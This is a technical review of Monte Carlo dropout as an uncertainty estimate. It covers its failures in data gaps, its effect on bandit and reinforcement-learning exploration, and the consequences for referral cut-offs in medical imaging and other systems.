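Djupskås and colleagues found that dropout variance rose when they raised the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 with 50 data points. The one-layer linear network shows no such effect, but the two results are compatible. All the readings in the linear case share one input, so the network can only fit their average, whereas a network with more than a thousand weights can bend towards individual noisy points. This probably requires larger contributions that partly cancel, which raises the dropout variance. Incomplete training could add to the effect, and is the likely reason for the smaller rise that Verdoja and Kyrki measured.

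If this explanation is right, the effect of noise should fade with more data points, because the network can no longer fit each one closely. Standardising the data cannot explain the rise, since extra noise makes the divisor larger and so shrinks the curve slightly. The rise also does not show that dropout was measuring epistemic uncertainty correctly. Near the data, the Gaussian process's variance also rose, but the Bayesian network's stayed about the same, so the two references differed on how large the increase should be.

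The study's larger limitation for tuning is that Djupskås and colleagues optimised the settings once and kept them for all experiments. One rate is unlikely to suit both 15 and 150 data points, so the results do not show how close a rate tuned to each dataset could come to the right average variance. The flat shape is harder to attribute to the rate, since multiplying a flat curve by a constant leaves it flat, though retraining at other rates might have changed the shape. The dropout networks also used ReLU units while the Bayesian network used smoother ones, so the two did not have exactly the same posterior. Djupskås and colleagues say that fully rejecting the method would require more experiments.

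### Uncertainty away from the data

Dropout variance sometimes grows away from the training data. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, it was almost zero near the data and larger elsewhere. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on part of the input range of a turbulence model and tested them on the whole range. Both the dropout uncertainty and the error rose outside the training region.

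The variance was far too small. On one of the two splits, the calibration error was 0.485 for dropout and 0.138 for an ensemble, and dropout had by far the worst likelihood of all the methods on both splits. The dropout rate was only 0.1 per cent in a network with 40 hidden units, so about 96 per cent of passes would drop no hidden units. A higher rate would have increased the variance and perhaps made the predictions less accurate. Tuning the rate can reduce this kind of error, but not the failure of the variance to rise in a gap in the data.

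Even with a high dropout rate, a model can be overconfident far from the training data. *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows* (2023) reports a test with five simulated classes and a dropout rate of 0.5. With little data, dropout gave highly confident predictions everywhere except at the boundaries between classes, while the Bayesian networks were uncertain over most of the input plane. As the data increased, the Bayesian networks became more certain and approached the true uncertainty in the classes, but the uncertainty from dropout did not fall.

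### A finite set of weight settings

Some critics object to the distribution over the weights itself. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object that the masks allow only a finite set of weight settings. In their linear model of ten weights, for which the exact posterior is known, none of the 1,024 settings the masks allowed matched the true weights.

They measured the divergence from the exact posterior p to the approximation, here called r:

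KL(p‖r) = average over p of ln(p/r)

This is infinite if r has zero probability in a region where p has some, so it was infinite for dropout. It was 3.2 for a Gaussian approximation with independent weights and 0.84 for the most flexible Gaussian tested.

The divergence is indeed infinite, but this is little guide to the quality of the predictions. A single trained network also has an infinite divergence, and so does a list of a million draws from the exact posterior, even though averaging over those draws would give almost perfect predictions. The divergence is also infinite at every dropout rate, so it is no help in choosing between rates. The absence of the true weights from the list is equally inconclusive, because even the exact posterior gives zero probability to any single point.

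Monte Carlo dropout represents even a single-peaked posterior as a set of separate weight settings. Their positions follow from the dropout masks rather than from what the data leave uncertain. Draws from the posterior would also be separate points, but they would tend to lie where the posterior probability is high.

Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which dropout changes the model by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero. Training then finds a single best value for each weight but leaves the mask probabilities at their prior values, whereas Bayesian inference would update those too. On this interpretation, a fixed rate does not respond to the number of training examples because it is a prior that training never updates.

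### The variational objective

Hron and colleagues examined the divergence in the opposite direction, from the approximation to the posterior. Variational inference minimises this divergence, but it is not properly defined for dropout. They showed that the two fixes in Gal's work, blurring the points and restricting the prior to a grid of values, lead to the same limit. The divergence grows without bound as the blur narrows or the grid becomes finer, but subtracting a quantity that does not depend on the weights leaves a finite remainder, which they call the quasi-KL divergence.

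The quasi-KL divergence leaves the usual weight updates unchanged, but minimising it does not guarantee a good approximation. When Hron and colleagues approximated a two-dimensional Gaussian with one confined to a line, the line that minimised the divergence followed the direction in which the original was widest. Even with this sensible choice, the approximation has no uncertainty in the perpendicular direction.

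The repaired objective may also be less reliable for choosing settings such as the variance of the prior. The ordinary evidence lower bound can never exceed the log probability of the data under the model, so users can choose these settings by maximising it. The repaired objective has a different upper limit, so maximising it may favour settings that make the posterior easy for dropout to approximate, rather than settings that explain the data well. Hron and colleagues suggest that this might be why Gal had to tune such settings by grid search. The same risk applies to learning the dropout rate if the rate is part of the model, a possibility that Gal left open.

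Their other main objection concerns a variant that multiplies each unit by Gaussian noise. The variant's usual prior generally does not produce a valid posterior. Dropout with masks of zeros and ones uses an ordinary Gaussian prior and does not have this problem.

### Judging the predictions instead

One reply to these objections is that users need good predictions, not a good distribution over weights. Foong and colleagues accept this premise, since for nearly all tasks the weights matter only through the predictions. Results from ensembles also support the reply. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) notes that neither ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout directly minimises a divergence to the true posterior or reaches it in any limit. Yet in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), an ensemble of 50 image classifiers came closer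 to the predictive probabilities from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than two established sampling methods did. Gaussian approximations with independent weights, which avoid the problem of a finite set, were particularly far off.

This reply answers the argument from infinite divergence, but the missing uncertainty in a gap is an error in the predictions. Foong and colleagues tested its practical effect on a dataset from naval engineering with 14 inputs. Each model began with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. They compared the final test errors with those from choosing examples at random:

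| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random | Dropout, chosen | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing which examples to train on cut the Gaussian process's error by about two thirds. Choosing them by dropout variance tripled the error of a network with one hidden layer and made little difference with more layers. The dropout variance stayed high in clusters that had already been sampled heavily, so more examples kept being chosen from them. The dropout rate was 0.05 throughout. Correcting only the average size of the variances could not have helped, because multiplying them all by the same factor would not have changed which example had the highest variance.

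A method can score well on standard benchmarks and still fail in this way. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Gaussian approximations with independent weights did well on the standard UCI regression tests but could fail catastrophically on versions that test predictions between separated regions of data. Those experiments did not test dropout, but the comparison of learned and hand-tuned dropout rates used the same collection of datasets.

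The gap problem matters most when there are few input variables, as in maps, time series and searches over a few settings. With many input variables, new examples may rarely lie between training examples, so the convexity theorem applies less directly to images. The naval data have 14 input variables but vary mostly along one direction, which makes gaps more likely. Foong and colleagues leave open how much of the success of approximate Bayesian networks in other applications is due to any resemblance to the exact posterior.

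## Consequences for agents that explore

An agent that learns by acting chooses its own training data, so an error in its uncertainty estimates affects what it learns next. An agent that underestimates its uncertainty gives up on actions it has misjudged, while one that overestimates it keeps trying actions it has good reason to reject. A fixed dropout rate can cause both errors in one run, underestimating uncertainty while data are scarce and overestimating it once they are plentiful.

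### Thompson sampling

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward whose mean it doesn't know. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, repeats three steps:

1. Draw one model from the posterior.
2. Choose the arm that is best according to that model.
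3. Observe the reward and update the posterior.

In Thompson sampling, the agent chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Dropout approximates this with little computation by replacing a draw from the posterior with one pass through the network using a random mask.

With two arms, each choice of the worse one costs the gap between their means, so

expected regret = gap × sum over steps of the probability of choosing the worse arm

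If that probability settles at a constant, regret grows in proportion to time. If it falls like 1/t, where t is the step number, regret grows only logarithmically. But if the agent stops trying an arm too early, it may never correct an early estimate that was too low. An exact posterior balances these risks because each arm's variance depends on how often the agent has tried that arm. A rarely tried arm stays uncertain, so the agent occasionally returns to it.

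Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, point out that errors in an agent's posterior are hard to detect because the agent's choices determine which data it collects. An agent stuck on one poor arm collects a lot of data about it and almost none about the others. Its approximate posterior may then be close to the exact posterior for that data, even though its regret is already very high. They also note that even exact Thompson sampling is not always the best strategy. For instance, it never chooses an arm that cannot be the best, even when trying that arm would reveal something useful about the others.

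### Regret at a fixed rate

Osband and colleagues analysed a bandit problem with two arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a reward of 1 is ½ for one arm and ½ + ε for the other, and the agent isn't told which is which. It estimates each arm's mean reward with a one-layer linear network of K units and no bias, and chooses an arm by Thompson sampling with dropout. According to their Lemma 4, expected regret at any fixed dropout rate grows at least in proportion to the number of steps T.

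The proof relies on a rare event. With probability qᴷ, the mask removes all K units for the better arm, which makes its sampled value zero. Rewards are never negative, so the worse arm's sampled value is at least zero. The worse arm therefore wins or ties, and if the agent breaks ties at random, it chooses the worse arm at least half the time. This can happen at every step, however much data the agent has, so

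expected regret after T steps ≥ (εqᴷ/2)·T

In the calculation just before the lemma, p is the probability of keeping a unit. Osband and colleagues put the exponent on p, but the argument works only if the exponent is on the probability of dropping a unit.

The bound is extremely loose. With K = 100, q = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, it guarantees a regret of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁸ after 10,000 steps. Osband and colleagues call it very conservative and say that a more precise analysis would show poor performance even in large networks. When the worse arm wins, it is usually because the two dropout distributions overlap.

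An output bias would invalidate the proof, since dropping every unit would then leave the bias instead of zero. But the dropout variance would disappear, as in Verdoja and Kyrki's experiment with a constant target, and the agent would always choose the arm with the higher average so far. Such a greedy agent has some fixed chance of settling on the worse arm, so its expected regret also grows in proportion to time.

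### A worked example

Suppose the arms have mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and each has its own network with K = 100 units. The figures below are rough calculations that treat the sampled values as normally distributed.

At q = 0.5, the dropout standard deviation is 10 per cent of the estimate. Once the estimates are accurate, the standard deviations for the two arms are 0.05 and 0.06, and the difference between the sampled values has a standard deviation of 0.078. The gap of 0.1 between the arms is 1.28 times this, so the agent chooses the worse arm about 10 per cent of the time. Its regret is therefore about 100 over 10,000 steps and 1,000 over 100,000. More reasonable posterior approximations achieve logarithmic regret in this problem, and that would rise by only a quarter over the same range.

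An agent using the exact posterior would choose the worse arm 10 per cent of the time after about 80 pulls of each arm, and about three times in a million after 1,000 pulls of each. At q = 0.5, the dropout agent continues to choose the worse arm about 10 per cent of the time, however many times it has pulled each arm.

Lowering the rate to 0.1 almost removes this cost but creates another problem. After ten pulls of the worse arm, the correct standard deviation is about 0.16 under a vague prior, while dropout reports 0.017. Suppose the better arm has been unlucky and averages 0.4, while the worse arm averages 0.5. An exact posterior would still choose the better arm about a third of the time, and would soon correct the mistake. With dropout, the chance depends on the rate:

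| Dropout rate q | Cost over 10,000 steps once estimates are accurate | How often the agent tries the better arm after the unlucky start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | once in 17 steps |
| 0.2 | 5 | once in 1,100 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | once in 700,000 steps |

If the agent begins with ten pulls of each arm, then in roughly 12 per cent of runs the better arm averages 0.4 or less and is behind. Not all of these runs stay stuck at q = 0.1, because a few early failures of the worse arm can bring its average down. But a run that stays stuck loses 1,000 in reward over 10,000 steps. If half of these runs stayed stuck, the average loss over all runs would be about 60.

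Dropout also adjusts the uncertainty in the wrong direction after a bad start. Its standard deviation is proportional to the estimate, so an arm that starts badly gets a smaller standard deviation than the other arm. If the better arm fails on every initial pull, its estimate is zero, and so is its dropout variance at any dropout rate. Once the other arm has succeeded, the agent will almost never try the better one again. With three initial pulls, the better arm fails all three times in about 6 per cent of runs. After the same three failures, a Bayesian agent that started with a uniform prior over means between 0 and 1 would still draw a value above 0.5 for that arm about 6 per cent of the time.

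For this gap and this network, a rate of 0.2 looks like a good compromise in the table and might perform well over 10,000 steps. But if the arms gave rewards of 0.50 and 0.52, an agent using the same rate would choose the worse one about 29 per cent of the time for ever. If each network had 1,000 units instead of 100, a rate of 0.2 would give less than half the spread that 0.1 gives here, and the agent would be even more likely to get stuck. Lemma 4 concerns the long run, so it does not rule out good results over a limited period with a well-chosen rate. But choosing that rate requires knowing roughly how far apart the arms' rewards are, which the agent is trying to find out.

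For the arm that pays 0.5, the matching rate after n pulls is roughly 100/(100 + n). It falls from 0.91 after ten pulls to 0.5 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000. A schedule based on total steps would not be enough, because a successful agent pulls the better arm far more often. After 9,500 pulls of the better arm and 500 of the worse one, the matching rates are about 0.007 and 0.17.

### When actions share a network

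The example gives each arm its own units, but agents commonly use one network with an output for each action. In such a network, a single forward pass applies the same dropout mask to every output, which can almost eliminate exploration.

Consider two arms that share the K units of a one-layer linear network, where training gives the first arm weight a on every unit and the second arm weight b. If S units survive the mask, the sampled values are aS and bS. The agent picks the arm with the larger weight whenever S is above zero, so it is greedy except when the mask removes all the units. At q = 0.5 and K = 100, each sampled value has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent of its mean, but the two values rise and fall together.

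In a network whose units contribute differently to each action, the difference between two sampled values has variance

(q/(1 − q)) Σ (aₖ − bₖ)²

where aₖ and bₖ are unit k's contributions to the two outputs and dropout acts on the last hidden layer. This variance controls exploration, and a user who tunes the rate to the variance of each output separately does not control it. For two independent arms, the correct variance of the difference is the sum of their posterior variances.

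### Contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information, the context, before each choice, and the best action depends on it. Riquelme and colleagues built such problems from real datasets and compared many ways of approximating the posterior. Their neural networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and one output per action, and the agents retrained them periodically as data arrived. The researchers ran each method 50 times on each problem, shuffling the contexts each time.

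The paper defines p as the probability of zeroing a unit and reports that 0.8 consistently worked better than 0.5. Another version used 0.95. These values make more sense as probabilities of keeping a unit, in which case the dropout rates were 0.2 and 0.05.

The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. The rank is an average over the whole set of problems, and lower is better for both:

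| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, settings chosen by hand | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 66.2 | 30.5 |
| Dropout, tuned on Mushroom | 2.7 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 10.2 | 63.7 | 20.3 |
| Greedy network, settings chosen by hand | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 | 28.7 |
| Greedy network, tuned on Mushroom | 4.3 | 2.4 | 32.5 | 10.7 | 68.4 | 29.8 |
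| Bayesian last layer, settings chosen by hand | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 | 22.0 |

Tuned dropout clearly improved on the greedy network, while dropout with hand-chosen settings ranked slightly below it. The dropout rate probably didn't cause the difference between the two dropout versions, because both used p = 0.8 and their listed settings differ only in how often and how long the agent retrained its network.

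Even the improvement over the greedy network may have little to do with exploration. Dropout was on both during training and while the agent chose actions, and Riquelme and colleagues regret not testing a version with dropout in training only. Without that test, it is hard to tell whether the improvement came from better predictions or better exploration. They also found that the randomness of ordinary training often provided enough exploration on its own.

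"Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown" introduced the wheel bandit to test exploration more directly. Each context is a random point in a circle of radius 1, and there are five actions. The first gives a reward of about 1.2 in every context. The other four give about 1.0 within a distance δ of the centre. Beyond δ, one of the four gives about 50, and which one depends on the quadrant. The large reward is available in a fraction 1 − δ² of contexts, which is about 10 per cent when δ = 0.95 and 2 per cent when δ = 0.99. An agent that settles on the first action too early will miss almost all of the large rewards.

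Dropout with hand-chosen settings did worse than the greedy network on this problem. Tuned dropout did better than every greedy network but was not competitive with the best methods. The best was probably the method with a Bayesian last layer, which Riquelme and colleagues call NeuralLinear. It performed almost ten times better than the greedy networks and their variants, including dropout. NeuralLinear uses a neural network to turn the context into features, then fits an exact Bayesian linear regression to those features for each action, so its uncertainty about an action falls as the agent collects data on that action.

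Another experiment used networks with a single linear layer, for which the exact posterior is available. On the Mushroom problem, regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random was 9.8 per cent for dropout, 10.0 per cent for the matching greedy agent and 2.2 per cent for the exact posterior. Dropout and the greedy agent differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on any of the six datasets, as one would expect if dropout hardly affected the choices. This comparison is only suggestive, because the paper does not specify which units dropout removed in a network without hidden layers. The exact posterior did worse than dropout on the Financial problem, where the greedy agent already did well, with regret of 5.7 per cent compared with 2.5 per cent for dropout.

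In the linear models, a variance of the right size was also not enough to keep regret low. One approximation kept the correct variance of each weight but ignored the correlations between weights. On the Mushroom problem, its regret was 87 per cent of the regret from choosing at random, compared with 2.4 per cent for the exact posterior with the same prior settings. Another approximation also ignored the correlations but had smaller variances, and its regret was 3.5 per cent. Riquelme and colleagues attribute the first approximation's poor results on a similar simulated problem to exploring too much in many directions at once. Both approximations are Gaussian, so the effect may not be the same size with dropout.

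### Rewards that arrive later

In reinforcement learning more generally, an action affects later situations as well as the immediate reward. Many agents estimate each action's value, the total reward to expect after taking it. A common way to explore is epsilon-greedy, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes takes a random one.

Gal and Ghahramani reported an early success for dropout in exploration. Their simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world with nine sensors and five actions. It gained reward for reaching red circles and lost reward for reaching green ones, with smaller rewards for walking straight and not facing walls. They compared epsilon-greedy exploration with Thompson sampling, using the same network design for both. Thompson sampling used a dropout rate of 0.1 and a new mask for every action. After an initial period of random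 moves, the dropout agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, while the epsilon-greedy agent took 175 batches.

The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to the agent still making random moves, whereas the epsilon-greedy agent had stopped exploring by then. Gal and colleagues later cited this as an example of the difficulty with a fixed or scheduled dropout rate. This behaviour is also what one would expect from Lemma 4. The dropout agent's early advantage is evidence that dropout can help exploration, but it comes from one small environment with frequent rewards. Dropout during training may also have helped the agent by reducing overfitting.

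### How value estimates lose uncertainty

Tuning the dropout rate cannot fix a separate problem in how these agents learn values. An action's value is the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, so agents train their estimate of the action's value towards a target that includes their estimate of the later value. If an agent is uncertain about the later value, it should be just as uncertain about an earlier action that leads there.

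Lemma 2 of Osband and colleagues shows how the usual training loses this uncertainty. Let the target Y have mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y², and let the estimate X have mean μ and variance s², with X and Y independent. The expected squared error is

E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − μ_Y)² + s² + σ_Y²

Training can change μ and s but not σ_Y. The loss is lowest at μ = μ_Y and s = 0, so the estimate ends up with the right mean but no uncertainty. Suppose a corridor leads to a room whose value has a standard deviation of 0.5. The value of entering the corridor should have the same standard deviation, but training drives it to zero.

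A dropout network with a fixed rate may not reach s = 0, because the masks keep changing its output. But the remaining variance depends on the rate and the weights, not on σ_Y. Lowering the rate would bring this variance closer to zero, while raising it would add uncertainty everywhere, including in corridors that lead to well-known rooms.

Ensembles can avoid the problem by training each network towards its own prediction of the later value. A network that predicts a higher value for the room than the others do then learns to predict a higher value for the corridor too, so the disagreement between networks spreads back to earlier steps. This works because X and Y are no longer independent. Osband and colleagues suggest that a variational method could instead use a loss that matches the whole distribution of the target.

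This problem cannot explain dropout's failures in bandits, because a bandit has no later situations. It can contribute to failures wherever an agent trains one value estimate on another.

### The chain environments

Osband and colleagues tested exploration over many steps with a family of grids. In each episode on a grid of size N, the agent starts in the top left corner and falls one row per step for N steps. One action moves it left and the other right, but which is which varies randomly from cell to cell. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and reaching the right-hand edge gives a reward of 1. Moving right every time yields a total of 0.99, while every other strategy yields zero or less, so random exploration takes on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to find the reward.

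In one experiment, small networks with 20 units were trained on grids of up to 60 rows. The tuning for dropout covered the rate and whether to keep one mask for a whole episode or draw a new one at each step. Even after tuning, dropout did not scale to large grids. The only method that did was an ensemble in which each network had its own random prior function. Its learning time grew roughly as N³ for a grid with N rows.

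The best setting used a dropout rate of 0.9 (each unit was kept with probability 0.1) and drew a new mask at every step. In theory, one mask per episode should be better, because it gives the agent a consistent set of values to follow over many steps. Heavy noise at every step worked best, which suggests that dropout helped mainly by making the agent's actions more random.

Until the agent finds the positive reward, it observes only rewards that are zero or slightly negative. The total penalty for moving right all the way is at most 0.01. In a one-layer network with equal weights, every dropout sample has the same sign as the estimate, so no sample can give moving right a value above zero, whatever the dropout rate. A real network has weights of both signs and may give varied predictions for cells the agent has not yet reached, but dropout does not ensure that these predictions are high enough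 to outweigh the penalty.

The random prior functions provide the missing optimism. Each network in the ensemble adds a fixed random function to its prediction, and training corrects the total only where there are data. In unvisited cells, some network is likely to predict a positive value, and the agent will go there when it acts on that network's predictions. The ensemble without prior functions also failed to scale, although it passes uncertainty back correctly. This suggests that the chain results are at least partly due to the lack of a prior, so they are weak evidence about the dropout rate.

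### Dropout in Atari games

Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, added dropout to the double deep Q-network, a standard agent for Atari video games that normally explores by epsilon-greedy. They tested it on four games chosen at random from the shorter runs in their study. They set the dropout rate to 0.5 because they were concerned that the samples would otherwise be almost identical.

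The dropout agent did worse than the standard agent on all four games, and sometimes worse than random play. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, its average never rose above −17 in 50 million steps. The standard agent reached 18.8 in 5 million, even though it was still making some random moves.

Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar's own method is close to NeuralLinear. It replaces the last layer of the same standard agent with Bayesian linear regression and draws new last-layer weights at intervals comparable to the length of a game. It scored 21 in Pong within 5 million steps, and its median score over 15 games was about three times the standard agent's.

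Like the dropout agent, the Bayesian agent does not pass uncertainty back between steps, because it trains its values towards targets computed from average weights. Lemma 2 therefore cannot explain why it succeeded where the dropout agent failed. The cause is more likely to be the size or pattern of the dropout noise, or the damage that heavy dropout did to learning. The dropout agent scored −17 at a rate of 0.5, but Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar did not try other rates, so their experiment does not separate these causes and gives little indication of how the agent would have done at 0.05.

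### A learned rate on cart-pole

Among these early experiments, Gal and colleagues' use of Concrete dropout is the best test of a changing dropout rate. Their agent had to balance a pendulum attached to a cart by pushing the cart. It used dropout in its dynamics model, a network that predicts how the cart and pendulum will move, and not in a value estimate. The agent therefore did not depend on the kind of training in Lemma 2.

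Earlier work on the same task used a fixed rate of 0.1, chosen by searching for a rate that balanced exploring and exploiting well over several episodes together. Repeating that search after every episode would be impractical, and a schedule of rates has to be designed in advance.

With Concrete dropout, the dropout rates fell as the agent collected more episodes, and so did the epistemic uncertainty for all four quantities the model predicted: the cart's position and velocity, and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The total reward was 16.5 over 25 time steps, the same as with the fixed rate.

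This result supports the claim that a learned rate can respond to new data without a search. It does not show that the uncertainty fell at the right speed, because there was no exact posterior for comparison. The rewards were equal, so the fixed rate caused no measurable loss on this task. A longer task, in which the agent's data increase a thousandfold, would be a harder test.

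## Consequences for thresholds, referrals and safety checks

In most systems that use Monte Carlo dropout, people use the reported uncertainty to decide which predictions to trust, not to guide exploration. A hospital that refers the most uncertain tenth of its scans to a radiologist uses only the order of the uncertainties. Their size matters when a machine stops because the standard deviation exceeds a limit, a robot stays two standard deviations away from a wall, or a program weights a sensor reading by the inverse of its variance.

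### Order and size

If every reported standard deviation is c times the correct one, the cases keep the same order of uncertainty, so the most uncertain tenth contains the same cases. But a limit of L on the reported value acts as a limit of L/c on the correct one.

The one-layer network with 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2 had a standard deviation of 0.22 for two very different datasets. The correct value was 1.77 for the first, which had 32 noisy readings, and 0.018 for the second, which had 3,200 precise ones. A rule that stops a machine when the standard deviation is above 1 would therefore wrongly let it continue on the first dataset, and a rule that lets it act only below 0.1 would wrongly block it on the second.

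A margin of two reported standard deviations is 0.44. With the 32 noisy readings, this margin contains the true value about 20 per cent of the time, instead of 95 per cent. With the 3,200 precise readings, it almost always contains the true value but is 12 times wider than necessary.

Weighting estimates by their reported variance can give a worse result than ignoring the network. Suppose a second instrument measures the same quantity with an independent error of standard deviation 0.5. Because the network reports a standard deviation of 0.22, its estimate gets about five sixths of the weight. When the readings are noisy, the network's estimate should get only 7 per cent, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5, three times that of the second instrument alone. When they are precise, the correct weight is 99.9 per cent, and the combined estimate's standard deviation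 is almost five times that of the network's own estimate.

A wrong scale can also change the ranking of cases if the user adds the dropout variance to a noise variance that differs between cases. Suppose one case has an epistemic variance of 0.04 and a noise variance of 0.01, while another has 0.01 and 0.03. The first has the larger total variance, 0.05 compared with 0.04. If the dropout variance is a quarter of the correct epistemic variance, the totals become 0.02 and 0.0325, and the order reverses. Ranking cases from different networks together is also unsafe. For example, the two datasets above would tie at 0.22, although their correct values differ by a factor of 100.

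Ranking predictions by uncertainty can work well within a single network. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained two designs of image classifier to recognise three types of brain tumour and scans without a tumour. The dropout rate was 0.3 in the final layers, and Sharma does not report tuning it. Referring the most uncertain 5 per cent of 1,112 test images raised accuracy on the rest from about 96 to 98 per cent, so that 5 per cent contained roughly half of the errors. The ranking was useful even though the networks' confidence differed from their accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. It used the entropy of the average predicted probabilities, which includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

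Referring a fixed share of cases has a drawback, because the system refers 5 per cent of a batch whether all the scans are routine or all are strange. To decide on each scan as it arrives, the user needs a cut-off, and then the size of the uncertainty estimate matters again.

### Cut-offs and retraining

A user can make up for a constant error in scale by fitting the cut-off to validation data. *Automated HER2 scoring with uncertainty quantification using lensfree holography and deep learning* (2026) describes a system that grades tissue samples for HER2, a protein whose level guides breast cancer treatment. The system uses a dropout rate of 0.7 and divides the network's confidence by the standard deviation over 256 passes. It rejects a prediction if this ratio is below a cut-off, which ranges from 11.6 to 21.2 depending on the grade. The researchers chose the cut-offs on validation data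 to catch more than 30 per cent of the errors while keeping as many correct predictions as possible. *Autonomous Uncertainty Quantification for Computational Point-of-care Sensors* (2025) applies a similar method to a rapid test for Lyme disease, with a dropout rate of 0.1 and a single cut-off.

Such cut-offs can work even if the variance is the wrong size, as long as its size stays the same. *GRAPE* (2026) shows how sensitive they can be. In an interactive system for diagnosing medical images, raising the cut-off on the dropout variance from 0.0001 to 0.0005 reduced the rate of false alarms from 25.1 to 0.5 per cent. Dividing all the variances by five would have had the same effect. In the linear formula, lowering the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.05 divides the variance by almost five.

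Retraining on more data can make a cut-off obsolete even if the dropout rate stays fixed. Suppose a user trains the one-layer network on 3,200 readings with σ = 10. The reported uncertainty of 0.22 is close to the correct value of 0.18, so the user decides to act only when the reported uncertainty is below 0.1. The correct value falls to 0.1 at 10,000 readings and 0.018 at 320,000, but the reported value stays at 0.22, so the user never acts.

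If the dropout rate is learned instead, retraining on more data can reverse referral decisions. In the earlier calculation for 500 weights and σ = 1, the rate that maximises the evidence lower bound gives a standard deviation of 0.25 at 3,200 readings and 0.018 at 32,000. A cut-off of 0.1 would refer every case before retraining and none afterwards, even though the correct standard deviation was below 0.02 throughout.

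In a real network, the standard deviation can drift up or down. In the chest X-ray study by Hauke and colleagues, training on more images lowered it, while training for too long raised it. A cut-off set on an earlier version of the network could therefore flag too few cases or too many.

The remedy is to set the cut-off again on held-out data after every retraining. Keeping the error rate among accepted cases constant lets referrals fall as the predictions improve, whereas keeping the share of referrals constant would send the same number of cases to a specialist even if the network had improved.

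### When the order is wrong

If dropout ranks predictions by their size instead of their uncertainty, no cut-off or change of scale can correct the ranking. Suppose a network without biases predicts two quantities, both with σ = 1. The first has a mean of 10 and 3,200 readings, and the second has a mean of 2 and 32 readings. The correct standard deviations are 0.018 and 0.18. With 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2, the dropout standard deviation is 2.2 per cent of each prediction, which gives 0.22 and 0.045. Someone who can check only one prediction and uses these values to choose will check the first, although it has a hundred times as much data. Raising the dropout rate increases both dropout standard deviations but keeps their ratio at five to one.

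A user can check for this by ranking the cases by the prediction alone or, for a classifier, by how close the predicted probability is to 0.5. If that ranking picks out nearly the same cases, the dropout passes have added little. Hauke and colleagues made this comparison on their test images, using a fixed dropout rate of 0.1. When one wrong and one right prediction were picked at random, the wrong one was less certain by the ordinary probability 74 per cent of the time. Adding the dropout standard deviation raised this to 77 per cent, a small but statistically clear improvement.

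Ranking cases by variance also fails if the variance stays flat across gaps in the data, because cases in the gaps then look no more uncertain than the rest.

### Evidence from medicine and astronomy

In the 2026 glioma study, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues chose a dropout rate of 0.25 after trying rates from 0.2 to 0.6. They compared the rates on calibration of the predicted probabilities, classification accuracy and the quality of the tumour outlines. None of these criteria measures whether the epistemic variance is the right size. They also compared the rates on the same 236 test cases they used for the final results, which may make those results slightly too favourable.

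They then tested whether ranking predictions by uncertainty places wrong ones above right ones. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The ensemble has five networks.

| Task | Dropout error rate | Dropout, total uncertainty | Dropout, epistemic part | Ensemble, total uncertainty |
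|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 18% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 10% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Tumour grade | 29% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Tumour outline | 17% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The first two rows are the genetic features. An outline counts as wrong if its overlap score is 0.7 or less. Dropout ranked errors about as well as the ensemble. The epistemic part of dropout's uncertainty was no better than its total uncertainty on any task and was clearly worse for the co-deletion, although only about 23 of the co-deletion predictions were wrong.

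Multiplying all the uncertainty values in any column by a constant would not change these results, so they give no evidence about the size of the uncertainty. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues did not test whether individual cases keep their rank when the dropout rate changes, but one of their results suggests that the order may change. When they averaged the uncertainty with most weight near the tumour's boundary, its correlation with the quality of the outline weakened markedly at high dropout rates. A change of scale alone would not have affected the correlation, so retraining at a higher rate must have changed something else too.

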